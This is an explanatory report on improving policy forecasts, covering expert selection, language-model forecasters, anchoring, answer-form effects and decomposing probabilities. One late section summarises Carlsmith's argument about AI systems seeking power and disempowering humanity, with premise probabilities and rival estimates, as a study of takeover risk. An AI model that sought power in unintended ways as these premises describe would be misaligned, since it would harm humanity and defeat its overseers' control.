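Academics are more worth recruiting when a ministry needs to predict the level of an outcome than when it only needs to rank its options. DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. All three groups made larger errors than the academics about the scores, and the online workers were much worse. But individuals in these groups ranked the conditions about as well as individual academics. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results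 (1 is a perfect ordering), against 0.83 for the academics' average. The online workers had mostly misjudged how hard people would work in general, which shifted all their forecasts up or down together without changing their order. A ministry that only wants to know which of several reminder letters will work best could therefore get a good answer from people with no training in economics.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whom to ask, because people on the platform who were more confident were less accurate. Vivalt explains that some people are overconfident about everything, while better forecasters tend to be more uncertain. However, a person's more confident answers tend to be slightly more accurate than their other answers. Suppose a bold forecaster misses by 10 points when very confident and by 12 when a little less so, while a cautious one misses by 4 when fairly unsure and by 6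 when very unsure. Both are more accurate when more confident, but a ministry that chose the more confident person would get the worse forecaster. It would do better to ask each person which of their own answers they trust most.

In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, by contrast, doctoral students, business students and online workers who expected to get more answers nearly right made smaller errors, though they were hardly any better at ranking the conditions. Vivalt notes that most of the literature also finds that confident people are more accurate. The negative result comes from a much larger set of studies, but the conflicting findings are a reason to ignore confidence when choosing people rather than to seek out the least confident.

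Past accuracy is more useful. DellaVigna and Pope compared how well people predicted one simple pay condition with how well they predicted the others. Among non-experts, a 100-point advantage in accuracy on the first condition went with a 30-point advantage on the rest, compared with only 9 points among academics. Using such measures, they picked out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then outperformed the academic experts by 15% on other conditions. They were much less successful at identifying the best academics. If a ministry can only recruit professors, asking more of them will probably help more than trying to find the best one.

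The platform's data also show that forecasters who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than other users, but making many forecasts did not in itself make people more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend giving more weight to forecasters with good records, as well as shrinking the predicted effects. A ministry without such records could ask its candidates to predict the results of a few trials that have not yet reported, and then wait for the results. If it can't wait, it could use trials that are complete but unpublished.

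### Superforecasters against specialists

Specialists may have more of an advantage on highly technical subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute had a chance to test this in 2025, when Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, was running a trial of whether large language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with very little instruction. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use several language models. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

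In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the difference between them, which is only a rough guide to the effect the group expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
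|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The actual rates correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of −9 to +6 points for the difference. So the language models may have helped a little, but even the superforecasters' forecast of eight points looks too high.

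The superforecasters were clearly closest on the success rates themselves. Virologists overestimated the rate in the internet-only group by more than 23 percentage points, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. On the difference between the internet-only and language-model groups, the virologists' 10 points was hardly worse than the superforecasters' 8, although the specialists as a whole did a good deal worse. The median forecast in every group of forecasters put the language-model group ahead, but it finished slightly behind.

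This evidence is weak because there were so few forecasters. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. As in the other studies, knowing the subject did not make people better at predicting the trial. This doesn't show that a ministry can do without virologists, who know things that the superforecasters may need to be told.

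### Asking a language model

Language models can now answer the same kind of question. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked them to forecast the effect on each outcome. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and they could not search the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts covering 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much the outcome usually varies.

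The model's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. It therefore beat the kind of rule that Bowen's behavioural scientists failed to beat. On the 538 questions for which Vivalt had standard errors, sampling error in the trial results accounted for 0.0091 of the average squared error of 0.0236.

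The models' forecasts also seem less optimistic than people's. For Astra and two other recent models, a forecast that was one point higher went with an actual effect that was 0.86 to 0.90 points higher, so their forecasts need only slight shrinking. The models' 80% ranges were also fairly accurate, containing the result between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models.

No people forecast the same studies, so Vivalt could not compare the models with experts directly. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans and outcomes that closely match those plans. Even so, a model costs so little that a ministry has little reason to leave one off its panel. But asking the same model ten times is no substitute for asking ten experts. When Vivalt repeated the forecasts, the two runs had a correlation of about 97%, so averaging them would remove little random error.

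### From trials to national policies

Trials mostly test small, well-specified treatments, whereas national policies are larger and often leave important details open. Vivalt found that models tended to forecast studies better when the researchers had written longer plans. DellaVigna and Pope gave their experts three actual results from the same task, from which they could judge roughly how hard people would work. A ministry planning a new tax can seldom offer comparable results, and without them experts may misjudge levels as badly as the online workers did.

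This also casts doubt on the finding that subject expertise doesn't help. A registered trial plan gives everybody a description of the setting, treatment and outcome, so a specialist has less private knowledge to draw on. With a national policy, a tax lawyer may know how firms will avoid a new levy, and an official may know that the agency that collects it has lost half its staff. A ministry could ask such people to write a briefing for forecasters with good records. This would use the specialists' knowledge without assuming they are best at turning it into a number.

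Another difficulty is that a programme's effect can shrink when it is extended from a trial to a whole country. Suppose researchers coach a few hundred unemployed people in how to find work, and 10% more of them have jobs a year later than in an uncoached group. Some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. If the government coaches every unemployed person, much of that advantage disappears because the coached are competing with each other. Someone who has learned to forecast trials accurately could therefore still overestimate the effect of the national programme, unless whoever writes the question reminds her to allow for this competition.

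The outcome of a national policy also depends on many things besides the policy. Suppose the coaching programme counts as a success if unemployment falls below 5%. A forecaster who knew the programme's exact effect on unemployment would still have to judge how likely a recession is before giving a probability of success. Her record of predicting trial results shows how well she estimates effects, but gives a ministry little evidence of how well she can judge the economy.

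Averaging works by arithmetic, so it applies to national policies too, but it reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. On political questions, they may share many. When Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan, they answered along political lines, and averaging fifty conservatives would only have produced the conservative answer. A ministry should therefore choose people who are likely to make different mistakes, even if this means including some with slightly worse records.

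It is less certain that a good record on trials carries over to larger questions. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median was 0.3%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately, the median was 0.18%, but the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a seventyfold difference. Nobody yet knows which of them is right.

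The advice to halve predicted effects is the hardest to generalise. It comes from studies that researchers chose to run and post on one platform, many of which tried to change people's behaviour through information, training or modest payments. Halving the forecast is a sensible start for a national version of such a programme, but other policies work more mechanically. If experts predict that abolishing a tax will reduce its revenue to zero, the ministry should not assume that half the revenue will remain. It should still doubt forecasts of how much people will work, spend or invest as a result, because those depend on behaviour.

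## How asking about several options together shifts the answers

A ministry can ask each forecaster about both plan A and plan B, or ask some about one plan and the rest about the other. An expert who has just given plan A 60% may start from that figure for plan B and adjust it too little, which makes the plans look more alike than she thinks they are. But seeing the plans side by side may also draw her attention to their differences and lead her to exaggerate them.

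### Starting from a figure and adjusting too little

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, found that it can happen even when nobody asks people to compare the number with the answer, as long as they pay enough attention to the number.

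When someone forecasts the outcomes of several policies, her last answer can act as an anchor for the next. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, confirmed that one estimate pulls the next towards it when both are on the same scale. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that experts' earlier answers also carried over into later ones. The amount of carryover depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page, and careful questionnaire design did not eliminate it.

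Suppose an adviser believes that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 20% chance, but her second answer is a weighted average of her belief (75%) and her first answer (25%). If plan A comes first, she says 60% for A and 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30% for B. If plan B comes first, she says 20% for B and 50% for A. Either way, her answers differ by 30 points, although her beliefs differ by 40. Randomising the order therefore keeps the survey from favouring either plan, but the gap is still too small. Only people's first answers, 60% for A and 20% for B, match their beliefs.

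Similar figures for two options don't prove anchoring. Forecasters who gave nearly the same figures for both results of the 2020 US election may have been anchoring, or may have thought the winner would make little difference. Asking for more than a single number may weaken anchoring. In an online experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found less anchoring when people spread their belief over a range of possible values than when they stated only an average.

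### Exaggerating what differs

*The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy* (Imas, Jung and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite error in three experiments. In one, 911 online workers searched for pictures of exotic flowers and submitted up to 30 links. Some earned 2 cents per link and others 10 cents, and neither group knew about the other rate. Another 1,194 people tried the task and predicted the average number of links submitted. A third predicted it for both rates, and the rest predicted it for one rate without knowing about the other.

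The remaining experiments used the same design. Workers dragged sliders to given positions on a screen for 1, 5 or 10 cents per ten sliders, or typed "a" and "b" alternately for ten minutes, earning 1 or 10 cents per 100 points for themselves or for the Red Cross. The table shows average output at the lowest and highest rates, with the difference in brackets.

| Task | Actual | Predicted by separate groups | Predicted jointly |
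|---|---|---|---|
| Flower links | 13.3 and 15.8 (+2.6) | 18.9 and 20.8 (+1.9) | 14.2 and 22.7 (+8.4) |
| Sliders | 44.0 and 43.2 (−0.8) | 55.5 and 60.2 (+4.7) | 44.9 and 64.2 (+19.3) |
| Typing for own pay | 1,657 and 1,609 (−48) | 1,743 and 1,796 (+53) | 1,638 and 1,901 (+263) |
| Typing for charity | 1,511 and 1,441 (−70) | 1,788 and 1,707 (−81) | 1,489 and 1,638 (+149) |

Higher pay clearly increased output only in the flower task, but people who predicted output at both pay rates together expected a large increase in every task. In the flower task, they expected an increase of 0.68 standard deviations. The actual increase was 0.21, and the separate groups' predictions implied 0.15.

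The separate groups predicted the level of output less accurately than the joint forecasters in three of the four rows, averaged over the rates in the table. The joint forecasters were almost exactly right about output at the lowest rate in every row, but they overestimated how much the higher rate would change it. The separate groups overestimated output at both rates, and most of that error cancelled out in the difference between the two.

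Imas and colleagues also showed that the exaggeration can lead to bad decisions. They had 108 people act as managers and choose which of the three groups of slider workers to hire. The managers' profit rose with the workers' output and fell with the wage. The 1-cent group was the most profitable, as the separate forecasts implied, but only 13% of managers chose it. More than half chose the 5-cent group, which would have been best if the joint forecasts had been right. On average the managers made about 18% less than they could have.

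The forecasters were members of the public, so experts might do better. But the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study also saw all the conditions together. They predicted that raising the charity payment from 1 to 10 cents would add 103 points, while the online forecasters who saw both rates predicted 149.

If most forecasts of trials come from people who see every treatment, as Imas and colleagues report, that may partly explain why forecasters overestimate effects. It also complicates Vivalt's advice to halve predicted effects. For the flower task, halving the joint forecast moves it closer to the true 2.6 links, to 4.2, but halving the separate forecast moves it further away, to 0.9. A ministry that uses separate panels and then halves their answers may be correcting the same error twice.

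Imas and colleagues think that joint forecasts would probably be more accurate than separate ones if the people affected by a policy also knew the alternatives. A worker who has only ever heard of 10 cents has no reason to find it generous, but one whose pay has just risen from 2 cents might well work harder. Reminder letters resemble the experiments because each household sees only one version. A change in income tax is different because taxpayers know what they paid last year and have probably heard the opposition's proposal. For such policies, forecasts may be more accurate if forecasters compare the options as the public will.

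Joint forecasts may also be better for ranking options, though Imas and colleagues only suggest this. In one encouraging comparison from their typing data, with a payment of 1 cent, people working for themselves scored 146 points more than people working for charity. The joint forecasters expected a gap of 149 points, while the groups that forecast each option separately expected people working for charity to score 45 points more.

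### What the answer box suggests

The design of the answer form can matter as much as the order of the options. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) asked 106 researchers and practitioners to predict the effects of three programmes that were still under study: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and food support in Burkina Faso. They randomly varied four features of the survey. The table shows the average of the 772 predictions in standard deviations.

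| Feature | Average predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Example in the instructions: 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Answer in the outcome's own units or in standard deviations | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Typed answer or slider | 0.16 or 0.17 |
| Slider from −0.5 to 0.5 or from −1 to 1 | 0.12 or 0.21 |

Only the width of the slider made a large difference. The wide slider raised low and high forecasts alike, and only one person moved the narrow slider all the way to 0.5, so the narrow slider wasn't simply cutting off high answers. People may have taken the ends of the scale as a hint about what was plausible, or they may have anchored on them.

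A wider slider can also change the comparison between options. With the narrow slider, forecasters expected cash alone and the full package of cash, assets and food support to each raise food consumption by 0.15 standard deviations. With the wide slider, they expected 0.22 from cash alone and 0.28 from the full package. These averages come from small groups, so the change may be partly chance. Typing answers avoids the influence of slider width, but typed forecasts were more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.25 compared with 0.16 for sliders.

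The list of possible outcomes also affects the probabilities people give. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people lean towards giving every listed outcome an equal share of the probability. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts showed it.

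Sometimes a question's wording is enough to suggest which options to consider. In a 2003 experiment, people read an extract from a letter of recommendation and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested two possibilities, that the candidate would succeed or would not, and 23% when it suggested one possibility per applicant. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and related experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the experiments and no consistent effect on people's choices. Asking for a range may not help, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same effect when people give a lower and an upper probability.

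A simple model treats the stated probability as a weighted average of the person's belief and an equal share. With *n* listed outcomes and a weight *w* on equal shares,

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w*/*n*.

Suppose *w* is 0.3 and an adviser believes that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 45% chance. If both questions list only success and failure, she says 50% for A and 46.5% for B. If both list success and three kinds of failure, she says 42.5% and 39%. The longer list lowers both probabilities by 7.5 points but doesn't change the 3.5-point gap or the ranking.

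Listing different outcomes for different options can reverse an adviser's ranking of them. Officials often know more about one plan and can name three ways it might fail. If they list all three for plan A but only "failure" for plan B, the adviser gives A a 42.5% chance of success and B 46.5%, even though she believes A is more likely to succeed. The organiser should therefore list the same outcomes for every option, even when more is known about one of them. Statistical correction is also possible in principle. The model in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) estimates a person's underlying belief from her answers to questions that divide the outcomes in different ways, but a ministry would need to collect those extra answers.

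### Forecasting what one favours

A forecaster may also rate a plan highly because she likes it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people consult their feelings about an activity when they judge its risks and benefits. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will tend to think it both useful and safe. People who were given favourable information about a technology's benefits also rated its risks lower. Time pressure strengthened this link between higher perceived benefit and lower perceived risk. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the information experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* and again found that people who saw more risk saw less benefit, but telling people that the benefits were low did not change their view of the risks.

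Having separate panels rate risk and benefit doesn't seem to remove the negative correlation between them. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020), Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues had about 600 Swedish adults rate 64 activities, from reading a book to taking ecstasy. Across the activities, average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.85 when the same people rated both, and at −0.86 when different groups did. Some of that correlation may be accurate, since taking ecstasy probably is both riskier and less beneficial than reading. The experiments that changed people's information are better evidence of a bias.

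This is harder to test on experts. In *Evaluating chemical risks* (1996), a survey of 312 British toxicologists, most respondents viewed the use of chemicals favourably and thought most of the risks were low. But they may like chemicals because they know them to be fairly safe.

Economic forecasts provide a closer test because they can be checked against outcomes. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) identified the party affiliations of professional forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), the data run from 1986 to 2023, the gap is 10–15% of average growth, and the two groups made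 similar predictions under Democratic presidents. The Republicans were less accurate when their own party held the presidency, and they became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. Forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates showed no such gap. Kay and colleagues attribute this difference to growth being harder to forecast, which gives prior beliefs more influence.

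This is only indirect evidence about policy-conditional forecasts, because the survey asked about growth under whichever president was in office. It also does not show that liking tax cuts caused the optimism, since someone who believes that tax cuts raise growth has a reason to become a Republican. Either way, optimism about only one option distorts a ministry's comparison. After collecting the forecasts, the ministry could ask forecasters which plan they favour and check whether the estimated gap between the plans depends on that preference.

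### Choosing a procedure

Separate panels have a good record of estimating differences between plans, but they need many people. Suppose *N* experts are available, their forecasts for each plan have standard deviation *σ*, and an expert's forecasts for the two plans have correlation *ρ*. If half the experts forecast each plan, the variance of the estimated difference is 4*σ*²/*N*. If every expert forecasts both, the variance is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*N*, because errors that an expert makes about both plans cancel.

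With 20 experts, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 9 points for separate panels and 3 for joint forecasts. Assuming separate panels are unbiased, they give the smaller expected squared error only if asking jointly would distort the gap by more than about 8.5 points. With 200 experts, that threshold falls to 2.7 points. The distortion in the flower task was large enough that separate panels would have been better even with eight forecasters, four for each rate.

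Experts may be unable to judge one option in isolation when the alternatives are well known. An energy economist asked about a carbon tax will probably think of emissions trading even if the question does not mention it.

Asking every expert about both plans in random order makes the best use of a small panel and is probably the best way to rank the plans. The random order keeps the ministry from always giving one plan the advantage of coming first, but anchoring or exaggeration can still distort the estimated gap between them.

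A ministry could also ask experts directly how many percentage points plan A would add to the chance of success compared with plan B. This gives the ministry the number it needs without subtracting one distorted probability from another. But the forecasts that moved with the width of the slider were also forecasts of differences, so experts would need to type their answers or use a carefully chosen scale. The difference also doesn't show whether either plan is likely to work.

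Finally, the organiser can ask for both levels, show the expert the difference they imply, and ask whether she believes it. An expert who has said 60% and 30% may realise that she doesn't think plan A would add 30 percentage points. This catches slips and some careless anchoring, though she may defend a figure simply because she has already given it. If the ministry also asked her for the difference directly, a mismatch shows that at least one answer needs more thought. She may have got that difference by subtracting one level from the other, so a match is little evidence that her answers are sound.

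An organiser can combine separate and joint questioning. Each expert first forecasts the outcome under one randomly chosen plan, without being told that a second question will follow. She then forecasts the outcome under the other plan, sees both answers and the implied difference, and may revise her answers. The organiser keeps every version, so the first answers can be treated as coming from separate panels and the final answers as joint forecasts.

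### A test for anchoring

The same survey can show whether anchoring is happening. The organiser calculates the gap between the plans twice, once from people's first answers and once from their second. For the adviser who believed 60% and 20%, the gap is 40 points in first answers (60 − 20) and 20 points in second answers (50 − 30). A smaller gap in second answers suggests anchoring, and a larger one suggests exaggeration.

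Few expert panels are big enough to give a clear result. With 30 experts seeing each plan first, and the same spread and correlation as before, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so a fall from 40 points to 20 would be barely detectable. The organiser can repeat the test with several pairs of plans, randomising the order each time, although people will expect an alternative after the first pair. It is cheaper to test the questionnaire on a few hundred students or online workers before any expert sees it.

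Another version varies the sample answer in the instructions. Half the forecasters see 10% and half see 70%, with a note that the figure is arbitrary. The organiser divides the difference between the two groups' average forecasts by 60 points, the difference between the samples. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, this ratio was 20/55, or 0.36, using medians. For the example values in the survey by DellaVigna and colleagues, it was about 0.05, an effect small enough that an organiser could ignore it. If the ratio is closer to a third, the organiser should remove every unnecessary number from the page, including last year's forecast and the minister's target.

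## Breaking the forecast into steps

So far, each forecaster has given plan A's chance of success as a single figure. An organiser can instead ask the forecaster to calculate it by decomposition. The forecaster lists the events between adoption and success, estimates the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds the results for the paths that end in success.

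Suppose plan A aims to insulate 100,000 homes by the end of next year. An adviser thinks meeting that target depends mainly on whether parliament approves the money by March and whether enough builders then sign up.

| Path to success | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Money by March, enough builders | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 | 42% |
| Money by March, too few builders | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 5% |
| Money late | 0.2 × 0.1 | 2% |

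The total is about 49%. The last two rows are easy to forget because they describe success by unplanned routes, but without them the adviser's estimate would be 42%. The 0.7 must be the chance that enough builders sign up once parliament has approved the money. Before the vote, her estimate that enough builders will sign up should be lower if a late vote would put them off.

Only the adoption of plan A is imposed, so the adviser can reason about the later events as usual. If builders mostly sign up when other work is scarce, her 75% should allow for a weak economy.

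### How errors multiply

Some plans need several things to go right in a row. If a plan has five steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance. At 80% per step the chance falls to 33%, and at 70% it falls to 17%. An adviser who estimates 80% for each step when the true figure is 90% therefore underestimates the plan's chance of success by 26 percentage points.

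Errors that vary at random from step to step distort the product less than errors that all run in the same direction, because some of them cancel. If each of the five probabilities has a random error of about 10% of its value, the typical error in the product is about 22%, which is 10% times the square root of five. If all five are 10% too low, the product is 41% too low.

An adviser can rank two plans correctly while badly misjudging each plan's chance of success. Suppose plans A and B share their first four steps, each with a true chance of 90%, and the last step has a 90% chance under A and 70% under B. The plans then have a 59% and a 46% chance of success. An adviser who puts each shared step at 80% but judges the last step correctly will estimate 37% and 29%. Both estimates are far too low, and the gap has shrunk from 13 points to 8, but plan A still ranks first. If the ministry only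 needs to rank the plans, it can skip the shared steps and ask about the last one.

### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

The experiments mostly concern quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people. Some people estimated each quantity directly, and others calculated it by multiplying components. The table shows the typical factor by which people missed the true figure for six of the ten quantities. A factor of 1 is perfect, and 2 means half or double the true figure.

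| Quantity | Estimated directly | Built up from components |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, often enormously, but reduced it for three of the four small quantities. For the number of Argentine immigrants, people's estimates of the components varied as widely as their direct estimates of the total, and they got the population of the United States wrong by a factor of about two. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition improved all nine estimates of large, uncertain quantities but made no overall difference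 to the other six. They recommend it only when the total is both extreme and uncertain, and the components are easier to judge.

None of MacGregor and Armstrong's ten quantities was the probability of an event, so their results apply only indirectly to policy forecasts. A tiny probability is probably hard to judge for the same reason as a huge number. They put the chance that an American will die of botulism next year at one in 100 million, and they expect people to guess too high in such cases. By this reasoning, decomposition is more promising for the risk that a policy leads to nuclear war than for plan A, whose chance of success is near the middle of the scale. It may still be worth trying for plan A if the ministry has records on some steps, such as how often parliament approves funding on time, or can ask a different specialist about each step.

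A forecaster can also split a question by circumstances instead of by steps, estimating a quantity under each of several possible conditions and weighting the answers by how likely the conditions are. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) deals with this method. Suppose an adviser thinks plan A has a 60% chance of success if the economy grows and 20% if it doesn't, and that growth has a 50% chance. The weighted average is 40%. If her two estimates of success have independent random errors of 10 points, the average has an error of about 7. She may also be 10 points out on the chance of growth, which raises the error to about 8, but this is still better than a direct estimate with an error of 10 points.

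But if the chances of success were 90% with growth and 10% without it, a mistake about growth would matter much more. The total error would be about 11 points, slightly more than the error of a direct estimate. Splitting a forecast by a factor that decides the outcome makes little sense if the forecaster can't predict that factor either.

### The multiple-stage objection

Some people distrust a long series of probabilities even when each one looks reasonable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an online encyclopaedia entry, explains that Silver listed six stages Trump would need to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%.

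Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, named this the multiple-stage fallacy and finds three faults in such arguments. Forecasters don't adjust their probabilities for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones went well. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid very high probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The first fault can be large. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass with 40%. His chance at the first stage was then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, as Silver thought. But each success would be evidence that he was strong. His chance of passing all six stages was

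0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%,

about seven times what six 50% chances give. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two would be 72%. These figures are invented, and 11% is still a low forecast, but they show how someone could be right about the first stage and badly wrong about the last.

It is harder to tell whether an estimate has this problem when nobody knows the outcome. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), estimated the chance that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

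1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
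6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith discusses the objection himself. He calls the estimate a lower bound, because AI could cause such a catastrophe without all six premises being true. His version with only three premises also gives about 5%. But he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the number of steps made no difference. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

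Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that even this is probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. Soares and Carlsmith used the same three premises, so the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from their disagreement about AI, not from the number of steps.

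Superforecasters who assessed the six premises provide some evidence for Yudkowsky's worry. Their median probabilities for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but as a group they gave the whole argument 1%. The difference is in the direction he predicts, but it isn't proof, because a product of medians need not equal the median of people's own products.

Carlsmith replies that a direct forecast has its own bias, because it can hide how many things need to go a particular way. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps and that he could see only one likely path. He wanted to see how the method performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.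 A forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Multiplying can also make a disaster look too likely. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. If people set the probability of every step too low, the outcome that needs all the steps will look too unlikely. That outcome is catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument and survival in Harms's example.

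So a ministry comparing plans has to divide them into the same number of steps. Suppose plans A and B both have a 60% chance of success, but officials divide A into eight steps and B into three. An adviser who puts the probability of every step 5% too low will give A 40% and B 51%, so the plan that officials have thought through in more detail looks worse. The organiser can use the same steps for both plans, and can ask the adviser for a direct estimate of each plan's chance of success before showing any steps. If the direct estimate differs from the product of the step probabilities, the adviser should work out why before choosing between them.

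### The nuclear escalation workshops

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to decompose a probability that may be very small. In 2024 the endowment, an American think tank, ran three one-day workshops, on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 experts who completed the exercise included skilled forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and country specialists. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, all of which had already killed 25 people. There were six thresholds:

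- 0: the initial crisis
- 1: 100 additional deaths
- 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- 4: the United States uses one
- 5: the adversary uses one against a US state, which counted as all-out war

Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also add probabilities for skipping a threshold, such as going directly from threshold 0 to threshold 2. They discussed how each threshold might be crossed but did not share their estimates.

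Participants' estimates of the probability of all-out war in one of the China crises spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out war would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. If escalation had to cross every threshold, the first participant would need to give each of the five steps a probability of about 62% to reach that overall estimate, and the second about one in 15,000.

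The Carnegie Endowment attributes the spread to profound disagreement about how escalation works, not to forecasting as a method. That probably explains much of it, but multiplying probabilities across steps widens any disagreement. Two experts who say 10% and 1% at each of five steps end up a factor of 100,000 apart. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities even after practising them. The estimates were too far apart for the workshops to show whether, for example, a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China.

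Participants said in discussion that it was very hard to predict how a crisis would unfold, but they gave confident forecasts. There are 16 pathways from the initial crisis to all-out war, depending on which thresholds the crisis skips. On average, participants put 70–75% of the probability of all-out war on a single pathway, when an even split would give each about 6%. They also disagreed about which pathway was most likely, with between five and eight different favourites in each crisis. In one of the North Korea crises, one participant was 99.999% sure that any all-out war would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after the crisis had crossed every threshold in turn.

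The answer sheet may have caused some of this confidence. Anyone who left out all the optional jumps put 100% on the step-by-step pathway, whether or not they meant to. But among participants who gave at least one jump, those who gave more jumps were no less confident in their favourite.

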